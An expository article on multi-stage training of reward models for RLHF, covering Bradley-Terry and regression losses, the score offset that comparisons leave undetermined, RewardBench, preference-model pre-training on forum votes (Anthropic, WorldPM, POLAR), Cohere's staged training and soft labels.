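# Multi-stage training of reward models and the normalisation of their scores

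## What a reward model learns and what its score means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers use reward models because people cannot grade every response a language model produces during training. Instead, people judge a sample of responses, the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers use it to score the rest. They can use the scores to steer a language model towards better responses, choose one response from several, or keep poor responses out of a training set. Many reward models go through several rounds of training on different kinds of data, and many developers transform the raw scores before using them. Whether either practice helps depends on what the score means, which is often less than its apparent precision suggests.

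Reward models are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for fitting a language model to human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. OpenAI first fine-tuned its language model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by contractors. Labellers then ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model to make responses with high scores more probable. The language model whose responses are scored is called the policy. The algorithm subtracts a penalty from the score when the policy drifts from its starting point, partly because the reward model is accurate only on text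 similar to its training data.

### From language model to reward model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, at each position. Its output layer turns the hidden state into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these numbers determine the probabilities of the next token. To obtain a reward model, developers remove the output layer and attach a linear layer with a single output. In their statistical survey, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the score as

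$$r(x,y)=\eta^{\top}\phi(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\phi(x,y)$ typically the hidden state at the last token, and $\eta$ a list of weights. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model the hidden state has 4,096 entries, so the new layer adds about 4,096 weights to a network of seven billion. The last token is a sensible place to read off the score because each position draws only on the text up to that point, and only the last position has the whole response behind it.

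Training then adjusts the whole network, including the new layer. The reward model can be smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for a 175-billion-parameter policy, because this saved computation and because training reward models at the larger size could be unstable.

### The two basic losses

Most reward models learn from preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. To turn such labels into scores, developers borrow a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for rating competitors from the results of their matches. It makes the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depend on the difference between the two scores:

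$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose a reward model gives two responses scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so the model predicts that labellers choose the first response 73% of the time. Adding 5 to both scores gives 6.2 and 5.2, but the difference is still 1 and the prediction is still 73%.

The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the labeller's choice. In the example, it is 0.31 if the labeller chose the first response and 1.31 if the labeller chose the second. Training lowers the average loss by raising the chosen response's score relative to the other's where the model had the order wrong or the gap too small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

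The regression loss applies to single responses. A rater gives a response a mark $s$, for example on a scale from 1 to 5, and the loss is $(r(x,y)-s)^2$. If raters gave the two earlier responses marks of 4 and 3, the model's scores of 1.2 and 0.2 are each 2.8 too low, and each response has a loss of 7.84. Adding 2.8 to both scores reduces the regression loss to zero. The Bradley-Terry loss on the pair is 0.31 both before and after this change.

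### The constant that comparisons leave open

The example generalises. Take any reward model and add to its scores an amount $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$\big(r(x,y_1)+f(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_2)+f(x)\big)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),$$

so every predicted preference, and with it the loss on every pair, is the same as before. The amount may be 5 for one prompt and −40 for the next. The gradient of the loss tells the same story: a pair pushes the score of the better response up and the score of the worse one down by equal amounts, and applies no force to their common level.

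This matters when someone compares scores across prompts. Suppose the responses to one prompt score 1.2 and 0.2, and those to another score 0.9 and −0.5. A rule that accepts everything above 1 keeps one of the four responses. A second reward model that adds 5 to the other prompt's scores fits the preference data equally well, but the same rule now keeps three. In practice the constants are unlikely to differ this much, because one network with shared weights computes all the scores. But their levels still depend on the starting weights and the course of training, and the labels do not determine them.

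A single score can't be read as a probability either. The logistic function turns a score of 1.2 into 0.77, but this isn't the chance that the response is good, because adding 5 to every score would raise it to 0.998 without changing how the model compares responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that uses which need calibrated confidence, such as safety gating, require an extra step to convert scores into probabilities.

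The zero point of a reward model's scores has to be set using something other than the preference pairs. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that in general many reward functions maximise the likelihood of the preference data, and that the solution becomes unique once the reward of one reference action is known. An outside option, which lets the annotator reject every response offered, could supply such a reference. Ouyang and colleagues used a simpler method, adding a constant to their reward model so that the contractors' own example answers scored 0 on average. Because the constant is the same for every prompt, differences in score level between prompts remain.

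Even the differences between scores can match labellers' preferences exactly only if those preferences are consistent with one another. If labellers prefer A to B with probability 0.73 and B to C with probability 0.73, each gap is 1, so the gap from A to C must be 2 and labellers should prefer A to C with probability 0.88. If they instead split evenly on A and C, no set of scores fits all three results. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that exact scores exist if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons, and that they are then unique up to an additive constant. Developers fit the model whether or not this condition holds. Meeting the condition does not prove that the scores measure quality, because a consistent habit among labellers, such as a liking for familiar formats, also satisfies it and ends up in the scores.

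### Order, differences and a fixed zero

A score can therefore carry three kinds of information, and uses of reward models differ in which of them they need.

| Information | What it tells | A use that needs it | Bradley-Terry loss on pairs | Regression loss on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Which of two responses is better | Keeping the best of several responses | Yes, within a prompt | Yes, also between prompts |
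| Differences | How much better | Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift | Yes, within a prompt, as log odds | Yes, in rating points |
| Fixed zero | Whether a response is good enough by itself | Accepting every response above one threshold | No | Yes, as far as raters share a standard |

In reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the starting model, the best policy depends on the differences between a prompt's scores, but not on where their zero lies. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and proves that equivalent functions lead to the same best policy. That policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities for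 the prompt sum to one. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores multiplies the probabilities of all its responses by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. Multiplying the scores, however, changes the policy. With $\beta=1$ and two responses that the starting model finds equally likely, scores of 1.2 and 0.2 make the better response 2.7 times as likely as the worse. Doubling the scores to 2.4 and 0.4 preserves the order but makes the better response 7.4 times as likely.

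Regression on individual scores appears to supply both score differences and a zero point. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives a formal reason to think it supplies the differences: if the squared error on individual scores is small, the score differences are close to the true ones, and so are the preference probabilities computed from them. However, the lemma derives the true probabilities from the labelled scores. Nothing guarantees that one point on a real rating scale equals one unit of log odds, or that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 4 to 5. The zero point is similarly unreliable because the meaning of a mark depends on the rating instructions and the raters' habits, so a strict rater may give a 3 where a lenient one would give a 4.

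### When the Bradley-Terry model is justified

The Bradley-Terry model came from a setting with far more data per competitor than reward modelling has. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models by human votes, where 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times and each took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modelling each response is a competitor and typically appears in a single comparison, so $N$ responses yield $N/2$ comparisons. That is too few to estimate a separate score for each response, because the number of random comparisons needed grows at least as fast as $N\log N$. A new response that had never been compared would have no score.

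The method works because the network learns one function from a numerical representation of the text to a score, instead of estimating each response's score separately. Comparisons involving one response therefore inform the scores of similar ones, including responses that have not yet been compared. Sun and colleagues prove that for a network of suitable size the predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, and that the score differences approach the true differences over most of the representation space. They assume that each response has a definite underlying value, that each annotator compares two values after adding a personal bias to each, and that the difference between the biases follows a logistic distribution. Normally distributed biases would lead to a rival model, Thurstone's. The true reward must also vary smoothly with the representation.

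The proof bounds the error in probabilities, and converting this to an error in scores multiplies it by roughly $1/(p(1-p))$. That factor is 4 for an even match but about 100 when labellers choose one response 99 times in 100. Lopsided pairs therefore show which response is better but give little information about the size of the difference, and Sun and colleagues advise comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. The bound is also on the average error over pairs like those compared. If every pair comes from within a single prompt, the guarantee covers only score differences within prompts, and each prompt's scores could still be shifted by a different constant.

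Sun and colleagues justify the model but argue that developers may not need it. To find the best response, developers can use any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward, because it preserves the ranking. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) repeat this argument in the peer-reviewed version, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*. As an alternative, they propose an ordinary classifier that takes each response separately, learns to predict whether it won or lost its comparison, and uses the log odds of winning as the score. This score does have a zero, but it marks even odds against a random opponent rather than a response that is good enough.

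To test the idea, they ran more than 12,000 experiments with six language models and Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models supplied the labels in place of annotators, with artificial errors in 5% to 38% of them. Each new reward model was judged by the quality of the response it picked out of 500. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models and lost less as errors increased, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. The result is good evidence for uses that depend only on the order of the scores, such as picking one response out of 500. It does not carry over to reinforcement learning with a penalty, where the doubled scores above changed the policy without changing the ranking.

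The theory does not require the two responses in a pair to answer the same prompt, and Sun and colleagues also trained reward models on pairs from different prompts. These models were better than those trained on ordinary pairs, especially where the responses to a single prompt were of similar quality. Comparisons across prompts also leave a single open constant for all the prompts they connect, rather than one per prompt. However, the annotators were reward models, which can compare any two responses. People may find it much harder to say whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre proof.

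### How RewardBench measures accuracy

Claims that a training method improves reward models usually rest on a benchmark, often RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (2024). Each item consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The reward model scores the two responses independently, and the item counts as a win if the chosen response scores higher. Accuracy is the percentage of wins, and guessing gives 50%.

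The original benchmark has four main sections: Chat (358 items), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). Items within a section generally have equal weight, except that in Reasoning the mathematics items together count as much as the code items. A fifth section, Prior Sets, averages results on older preference test sets and counts half as much as each of the others in the final score, partly because its labels are noisy. The leading open model in the 2024 paper, ArmoRM, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 on the main sections and 74.3 on Prior Sets, for a weighted average of 89.0.

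Accuracy in this sense measures only how a reward model orders responses to the same prompt. A chosen response that scores 1.0 above the rejected one counts the same as one that scores 0.001 above it, and adding any function $f(x)$ of the prompt to the scores leaves accuracy unchanged. A reward model may therefore gain several points on RewardBench while its score differences become less reliable or its score levels drift between prompts. A developer who plans to apply a score threshold cannot use the benchmark to check whether that threshold will remain valid.

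### What counts as a training stage

Here, a training stage is a training run that has its own data, loss or learning rate and starts from the previous run's final weights. For example, a developer might train a reward model in two stages, first on 100,000 pairs with noisy labels and then on 5,000 pairs that experts have checked.

The literature also uses "stage" for larger units. Rafailov and colleagues divide RLHF into three phases (supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning), while Liu and colleagues use "two-stage RLHF" to mean training a reward model and then optimising the policy. The reward model in such a two-stage pipeline may well have been trained in only one stage.

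Extra epochs, meaning further passes over the same data with the same settings, are not a new stage either. They add no information and can harm a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues found that theirs tended to overfit after a single epoch. It also overfit within one epoch when they shuffled all the comparisons from their rankings together, because each response then appeared in several separate updates. They fixed this by processing all comparisons for a prompt at once.

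The main alternative to staging is to mix all the data in one run. In the example, the expert pairs would then make up about one in 21 training examples throughout, and noisy labels would affect the weights until the last update. With two stages, the last updates all come from the experts' labels, at the risk that the network loses some of what it learned from the larger set. A fair test of staging needs a mixed run on the same data, because a comparison with the first stage alone cannot separate the effect of the order from the effect of having more labels. Staging also allows the loss to change between stages, which changes the information in the score. For example, a run on ratings sets the level of the scores, but a later run on pairs does nothing to keep it there.

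## A first stage on large public preference data

Human labels are expensive, but public websites already hold millions of votes on which texts readers prefer. Preference model pre-training uses these votes in an extra training stage, after a language model has learned to predict text and before developers fine-tune it on human labels. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed this stage in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), hoping to reduce the number of careful labels a reward model needs.

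### Votes, comments and reverted edits

Most of Anthropic's data came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Askell and colleagues gave each answer a mark of $\log_2(1+\text{upvotes})$, rounded to a whole number, and added 1 if the asker accepted the answer. They then paired answers to the same question that had different marks. Without the added point, answers with 8 and 11 upvotes get 3 and 4 and can be paired, but answers with 14 and 16 upvotes both get 4 and cannot. This gave 5.8 million training pairs. Reddit added 1.1 million pairs of comment threads that differ only in the last comment. Wikipedia added 1.4 million pairs, each showing a section before and after an editor reverted suspected vandalism.

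Askell and colleagues then fine-tuned on seven smaller datasets: human comparisons of summaries, a multiple-choice test of common sense called HellaSwag, and five sets of ethical judgements. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still improved, but by less. The gains appeared even when the votes had little obvious connection to the fine-tuning task.

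Askell and colleagues found that a network pre-trained only on comparisons at first did better than one that skipped this extra stage, but fell behind it as the number of fine-tuning pairs grew. Adding the ordinary language-modelling loss on the better text of each pair fixed this, although that loss alone was about as good as no extra stage. Askell and colleagues suspect that a network trained only on comparisons picks up trivial cues such as length.

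Another experiment suggests that the network learned shortcuts. Replacing the worse Reddit comment in each pair with text from a language model made the stage transfer much better to HellaSwag. But a language model wrote all of HellaSwag's wrong answers, so the network may simply have learned to recognise machine-written text.

### Two good/bad judgements from each pair

Suppose that readers preferred answer A to answer B. Askell and colleagues call ordinary training on such a pair ranked pre-training, and they found that another format usually transferred better. It puts the word "good" or "bad" before an answer and makes two comparisons out of one: A with "good" should score higher than A with "bad", and B with "bad" should score higher than B with "good". The network never compares A with B. Leaving out the prompt, what it learns about an answer $y$ is the margin

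$$d(y)=r(\text{good},y)-r(\text{bad},y),$$

and $\sigma(d(y))$ is its estimate of the probability that $y$ won its comparison. This is the same task as that of the classifiers that Sun and colleagues later proposed as reward models.

Averaged over the fine-tuning datasets, pre-training in the good/bad format gave accuracy about 5 points higher than ranked pre-training after 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2 points higher after 5,000, with wide variation between datasets. The result surprised some of the researchers, because a reward model is supposed to learn a ranking. Their explanation is that a network with a firm ranking of forum answers has to "unscramble" it when the fine-tuning data rank answers differently. The loss gives this some support. Adding the same amount to both $r(\text{good},y)$ and $r(\text{bad},y)$ doesn't change $d(y)$, so the good/bad format leaves the overall level of every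 answer open, while ranked pairs leave open only one level per prompt, and fine-tuning therefore has less to undo after good/bad pre-training.

Askell and colleagues tested the explanation on an artificial task. They put 676 two-letter symbols in a random order and pre-trained networks on copies of that order with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps. They then fine-tuned each network on the original order. Networks pre-trained on more heavily scrambled copies needed more fine-tuning examples, and beyond a certain amount of scrambling they did worse than a network with no pre-training. A good/bad version, with the top half of the symbols marked good, was about as useful as a moderately scrambled ranking. Converting a ranking to good/bad labels therefore gives up some benefit when the pre-training and fine-tuning rankings agree, but limits the damage when they don't. The test shows that unscrambling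 can slow fine-tuning, but not how much of the 5-point gain on real text comes from this effect.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained every reward model in three phases: language-model pre-training, preference model pre-training on the mixture of Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and fine-tuning on human feedback. They set the learning rate to 0.1 times the first phase's rate in the second phase and 0.01 times in the third. With a lower rate each example changes the weights less, so the final phase adjusts what the network has learned from the votes without replacing all of it. They made only one pass over the data in each phase, to limit overfitting. Because every reward model went through all three phases, the paper has no comparison that isolates the effect of the second.

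### Fifteen million pairs

These experiments, from 2021 and 2022, left open whether the stage keeps improving with more data and larger models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, took up that question in *WorldPM*. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.4% after training on Stack Exchange, 77.0% on Reddit and 69.0% on the question site Quora. Pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%, so voters there seem to reward qualities that matter well beyond mathematics. They then collected about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on them in a single pass.

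*WorldPM* says it follows the "binary" approach of Askell and colleagues, but its appendix describes ranked pairs. Wang and colleagues subtracted an answer's downvotes from its upvotes, counted acceptance as one more upvote, and labelled the answer with the higher total as the better of the two. In one training example, an answer with 11 votes beats one with 8. Neither the description nor the examples contain the words "good" and "bad" or a second comparison for each pair, so "binary" seems to mean only that one of two answers wins. The training description also mentions no language-modelling loss. *WorldPM* therefore provides no evidence for the good/bad conversion. If anything, its results suggest that a large ranked stage can transfer well without the two devices that Anthropic found important in 2021, though so much else has changed since then that the reason is unclear.

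The loss ignores the size of the vote margin, so an answer that leads by one vote counts as much as one that leads by fifty. To see whether close votes were too noisy to use, Wang and colleagues trained separate models on pairs with different margins. Models trained on margins of 1 or 2 votes reached 79.9% on RewardBench, against 85.2% for margins of 11 or more. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes answers with subtle errors, the models trained on small margins did better, with 75.2% against 71.1%. They concluded that the margin matters little, which is a fair summary of the five benchmarks taken together but not of RewardBench alone. Either way, the score differences reflect how predictably one kind of answer beats another, not how many votes it wins by. Because each pair compares answers to the same question, the data also don't determine the score level of each prompt, whether there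 are 15 thousand pairs or 15 million.

They also tried to clean the votes by discarding pairs in which an existing reward model scored the losing answer higher. This raised RewardBench accuracy from 69.0% to 85.4% on Quora but hardly helped on Stack Exchange. A model trained only on the discarded Stack Exchange pairs got about 20% on RewardBench, far below chance, so these votes are consistently opposed to the benchmark's labels. Wang and colleagues regard them as genuine preferences and kept them, though a developer who trusts the benchmark's labels would have reason to discard them.

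### Where more votes help

Wang and colleagues tracked the models' Bradley-Terry loss on twelve test sets during training. Three of the sets are adversarial, meaning that one response is well written but contains an inserted error, misses the question or is incomplete. On these, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size, roughly as a power law. Six sets have objectively correct answers, in areas such as programming, mathematics and science. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of these six, and the 7-billion model improved slightly on two but became worse on some of the harder ones. The 72-billion model improved on all six.

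The remaining three sets record subjective preferences: votes by users of Chatbot Arena, ratings by trained annotators in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and judgements by GPT-4. The loss on these sets soon stopped falling or began to rise at every model size.

A rising loss is limited evidence of failure, because the loss depends on the size of the score differences as well as their sign. If a model orders 65% of pairs correctly and all its score differences are 1, its average loss is 0.66. If the differences grow to 2 and the order of every pair stays the same, the loss rises to 0.83. The model has become overconfident, but it would still pick the same response out of several.

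The labels can be wrong too. One Chatbot Arena question asks whether $a+c$ must divide $b+d$ whenever $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$. The claim is false, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The voter preferred a response that claimed to prove it. WorldPM scored that response −1.84 and the one with a correct counterexample 0.76. It ranked the pair correctly, but its loss was 2.67 because the label was wrong.

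### Length and formatting

Wang and colleagues looked for a more systematic conflict between forum votes and subjective labels, and found one in style. They measured each response's length and its use of lists, headings and bold type, then fitted weights to predict the label from the differences in style and score. This adjustment hardly changed the loss on HelpSteer2 but changed it substantially on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, where the effect grew with training and model size. The people and the model that produced those labels seem to reward a polished appearance, while WorldPM relies on it less and less.

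When readers had preferred the longer of two answers, the model's accuracy reached 82% very early in training and stayed roughly constant. When they had preferred the shorter one, accuracy started at 57% and rose slowly with the logarithm of the number of pairs. Early in training, the model's choices also followed length more closely than the readers' own votes did. So a reward model can learn from a small number of forum votes that readers usually prefer longer answers, but it needs millions more to learn when they don't.

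The style adjustment also rescales the score differences, which removes the effect of overconfidence. With the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model outperformed the 7-billion-parameter model on the Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer2 labels but remained slightly behind on the GPT-4 labels. More votes still did not improve performance on the subjective sets. Style and overconfidence therefore explain only part of the result, and Wang and colleagues leave the rest as an open question.

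The conflict also affects when to stop training. The researchers generated 256 responses to each prompt, let WorldPM choose one, and had AI judges evaluate its choices. On Arena Hard, where the judge is told to look for concise answers, the choices improved until the reward model had seen about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge only has to say which output people would like best, the 72-billion-parameter model's choices were best at 0.6 million pairs, so tuning the length of this stage on AlpacaEval would have meant stopping after 4% of the data.

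### What remains after fine-tuning

Developers would normally fine-tune WorldPM before use. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on three public datasets: HelpSteer2 with about 7,000 pairs, UltraFeedback with 100,000 and RLHFlow with 800,000. Each time they compared the result with a model of the same size that had not been trained on the votes. *WorldPM* reports the gains as relative percentages, which makes them look somewhat larger than they are. For the 7-billion-parameter model with HelpSteer2, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning section rose from 88.02% to 96.44%, a gain of 8.4 points that the paper reports as 9.57%. The same model's score on PPE-IFEval, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions, fell from 58.81% to 57.34%.

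The table gives the changes in percentage points for seven of the 18 accuracy tests, and the unweighted average over all 18.

| Test | 7B, 7K pairs | 7B, 100K | 7B, 800K | 72B, 7K pairs | 72B, 100K | 72B, 800K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench reasoning | +8.4 | +3.0 | +0.9 | +1.6 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| RM-Bench code | +3.3 | +3.7 | +2.4 | +8.6 | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| RM-Bench mathematics | +5.3 | +3.6 | +3.9 | +4.9 | +4.1 | −1.6 |
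| PPE-IFEval (instructions) | −1.5 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +4.4 | +3.8 | +1.1 |
| PPE-Human (Chatbot Arena votes) | +1.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +1.9 | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| OffsetBias (adversarial) | +7.7 | +1.3 | +2.3 | +6.6 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| RewardBench safety | +3.9 | −2.3 | +1.2 | +1.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Average of all 18 tests | +2.6 | +1.2 | +1.3 | +3.3 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Tests with lower accuracy | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

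For the 72-billion model, the benefit shrinks steadily as the fine-tuning set grows and almost disappears at 800,000 pairs. For the 7-billion model, it halves between 7,000 and 100,000 pairs and then levels off. Part of the decline occurs because models fine-tuned on the larger sets start from higher accuracy, which leaves less room for improvement.

Comparisons across the datasets suggest that a developer with few labels can use free votes in place of a great many bought labels. After WorldPM and only 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model averages 81.3%. Without WorldPM, it averages 79.6% with 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs and 82.0% with 800,000 RLHFlow pairs. The 7-billion-parameter model shows much the same pattern. The datasets differ in quality and subject as well as size, so these results don't show how many labels a given number of votes can replace, and the 800,000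 pairs still give clearly better results on mathematics.

All these figures include the style adjustment, which Wang and colleagues fitted to the test labels. A developer who uses the raw scores has no such adjustment, and without it the benefit is often larger. On OffsetBias, the unadjusted result for the 7-billion-parameter model with HelpSteer2 pairs rises from 63.8% to 82.4%. Much of the benefit from the votes seems to come from making the model less sensitive to style, and the adjustment partly does the same for the comparison model.

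The experiment compares training with and without 15 million extra pairs, so it measures the value of adding the votes, not of training on them first. But a mixed run on the same data would be an odd alternative here. The HelpSteer2 pairs would make up about one example in 2,000 and would have little influence unless the developer repeated them or gave them extra weight.

Higher accuracy on pairs doesn't guarantee a better policy, so Wang and colleagues also used the reward models in reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Alibaba's own preference data, one starting from WorldPM. They then used each to train QwQ-32B, a language model from the same company. The policy trained with the WorldPM version scored higher on all five internal tests, by 7.9 points on code, 5.0 on following instructions, 4.6 on creative writing, 2.3 on mathematics and 1.1 on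 open questions. The gains on the public benchmarks were smaller: 2.1 points on Arena Hard and 0.1 on AlpacaEval. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of policies, and outsiders can't inspect the internal tests.

### Learning to tell policies apart

Votes are limited to the subjects that people discuss on forums, and they bring the voters' tastes with them. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, proposed a first stage that needs no preferences at all. Their method, POLAR, samples responses from a large pool of language models and trains a network to recognise which responses come from the same policy. The network takes a prompt $x$ and two responses and scores how well they match. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ come from one policy and $b$ from another, the loss is

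$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2)-r(x,a_1,b)\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, except that the response that should score higher is the one from the same policy rather than the one people preferred. A computer can generate the examples, so their number is limited only by computing time.

The argument for why this should produce a reward model starts from the formula for the best policy in reinforcement learning with a penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

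$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on }x,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\pi_{\text{init}}$ the starting one. A reward function thus describes how a desired policy differs from the current one, and Dou and colleagues conclude that a network good at detecting differences between policies has learned something that any reward needs. The step from the formula to the training task is loose. The formula compares how probable two policies make the same response, while POLAR judges whether two different responses have the same source. Habits of formatting may be enough for that.

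POLAR adds human judgement in a second stage, in which annotators rank three responses from one policy. The best becomes the reference, and the model is trained to rate the second-best as a closer match to it than the worst. POLAR then scores a new response by comparing it with a reference answer written by people or a strong language model. A developer therefore needs a good answer to each prompt before scoring anything, which is practical for a fixed set of training prompts but much less so for a filter on whatever users ask. The loss compares two scores that share both the prompt and the reference, so it leaves an additional constant undetermined, and a different reference for the same prompt can shift the whole scale.

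Dou and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model reached a preference accuracy of 81.0% on science and mathematics tasks, compared with 54.8% for leading reward models, and 85.5% on creative writing, compared with 57.9%. It was on average 5.8 percentage points more accurate than the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM. When used in reinforcement learning, it raised LLaMA 3.1 8B's average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%.

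The comparison with WorldPM is uneven because POLAR takes a reference answer as part of its input and WorldPM does not. Some of the margin may come from the reference. Three researchers at Fudan University also co-wrote both papers, so the comparison is not an independent test of either method.

Two papers from 2026 use other substitutes for annotated pairs. *WildReward* trains reward models on ordinary users' interactions with language models, and reports accuracy comparable to or better than that of conventional reward models. Its 8-billion-parameter version consistently beat the 4-billion one, which agrees with WorldPM's finding that larger models benefit more from such data. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* trains a small scoring layer on a frozen vision-language model to prefer an image's web caption to an altered copy, and uses human labels only to choose which layer of the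 network to read. At 32 billion parameters, the method matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on three benchmarks. However, two scoring layers trained on separate halves of the data tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations, meaning claims that the image does not support.

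## Noisy labels first, carefully checked labels last

Developers can also sort their preference pairs by reliability and train on the doubtful ones first. *Command A* (2025), a technical report by the AI company Cohere on its 111-billion-parameter language model, describes a reward model trained this way. For the first stage, Cohere took about 4 million pairs it classed as lower quality, relabelled them with an ensemble of several existing reward models, and trained the new reward model on them for one pass.

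The second stage used about 350,000 high-quality pairs. Some of their labels reflected how strongly annotators preferred one response, and others came from ensembles. When an ensemble's label contradicted the annotators', Cohere moved the pair to the first stage instead of discarding it.

The first stage used batches of 1,024 examples and a peak learning rate of $4\times10^{-5}$. The second stage used batches of 16 and a peak rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, about 13 times lower. The smaller batches offset much of the effect of the lower rate because they give more updates for the same amount of data. If the second stage also made a single pass over its data, it made about 5.6 times as many updates as the first, from less than a tenth as much data. The number of updates times the peak rate is a crude measure of how far training can move the weights, and by this measure the second stage could move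 them about 40% as far as the first.

Cohere says it used two stages to avoid memorisation, because its reward models' performance collapsed on a second epoch over the same data. This explains why the company avoided repeating pairs, but not why it separated them, since a mixed run over all 4.35 million pairs would also use each pair once. It probably separated them because the carefully checked labels would make up only 8% of a mixed run and have too little influence. Repeating those labels would risk memorisation, while training on them last increases their influence without repetition.

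A developer could get a similar effect in one run by multiplying the loss on the carefully checked pairs by a constant. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies data weighting to reward models, on the grounds that preference data are noisy, come from many sources and are often labelled by language models.

The finished reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench and averaged 72.3% on RMB, a benchmark that covers 49 kinds of real-world task. The report's section on reward models gives no score after the first stage and none for a run that mixed the data from both stages, so the contribution of staging is unknown. Results elsewhere in the report, from a different kind of model, hint that staging may help. When Cohere fine-tuned its language model for code, a second stage on only the best data improved scores on the main benchmarks and did almost no harm to tasks that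 appeared only in the first stage. But Cohere compared these results only with those from the first stage, not with a mixed run.

### Soft labels and the size of score differences

Cohere trained its reward model on soft labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines these as estimates of the true preference probability. If seven of ten annotators prefer the first response, for example, the soft label is 0.7. Write $d=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$ for the score difference and $t$ for the soft label. The loss and its gradient are

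$$L(d)=-t\log\sigma(d)-(1-t)\log\sigma(-d),\qquad L'(d)=\sigma(d)-t.$$

With $t=1$ this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Its gradient is negative at every value of $d$, so training always pushes the difference upwards, however large it already is. With a target below 1 the gradient reaches zero at

$$d=\log\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The best score difference is 6.9 for a target probability of 0.999, 1.4 for 0.8 and 0 for 0.5. If the current difference is 3, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.95, a plain label would increase it, whereas a target of 0.8 would reduce it.

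Cohere assigned 0.999 to its gold-standard pairs and 0.5 to gold-standard ties. The 0.999 is a convention, but it affects the scale of the scores. If the company had chosen 0.99, the optimal score difference would have been 4.6 instead of 6.9. The order of the responses, and therefore accuracy on RewardBench, could stay the same, but the policy from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would change. With $\beta=1$ and two responses that start out equally likely, a difference of 6.9 makes the better response 999 times as likely as the worse one, while a difference of 4.6 makes it only 99 times as likely.

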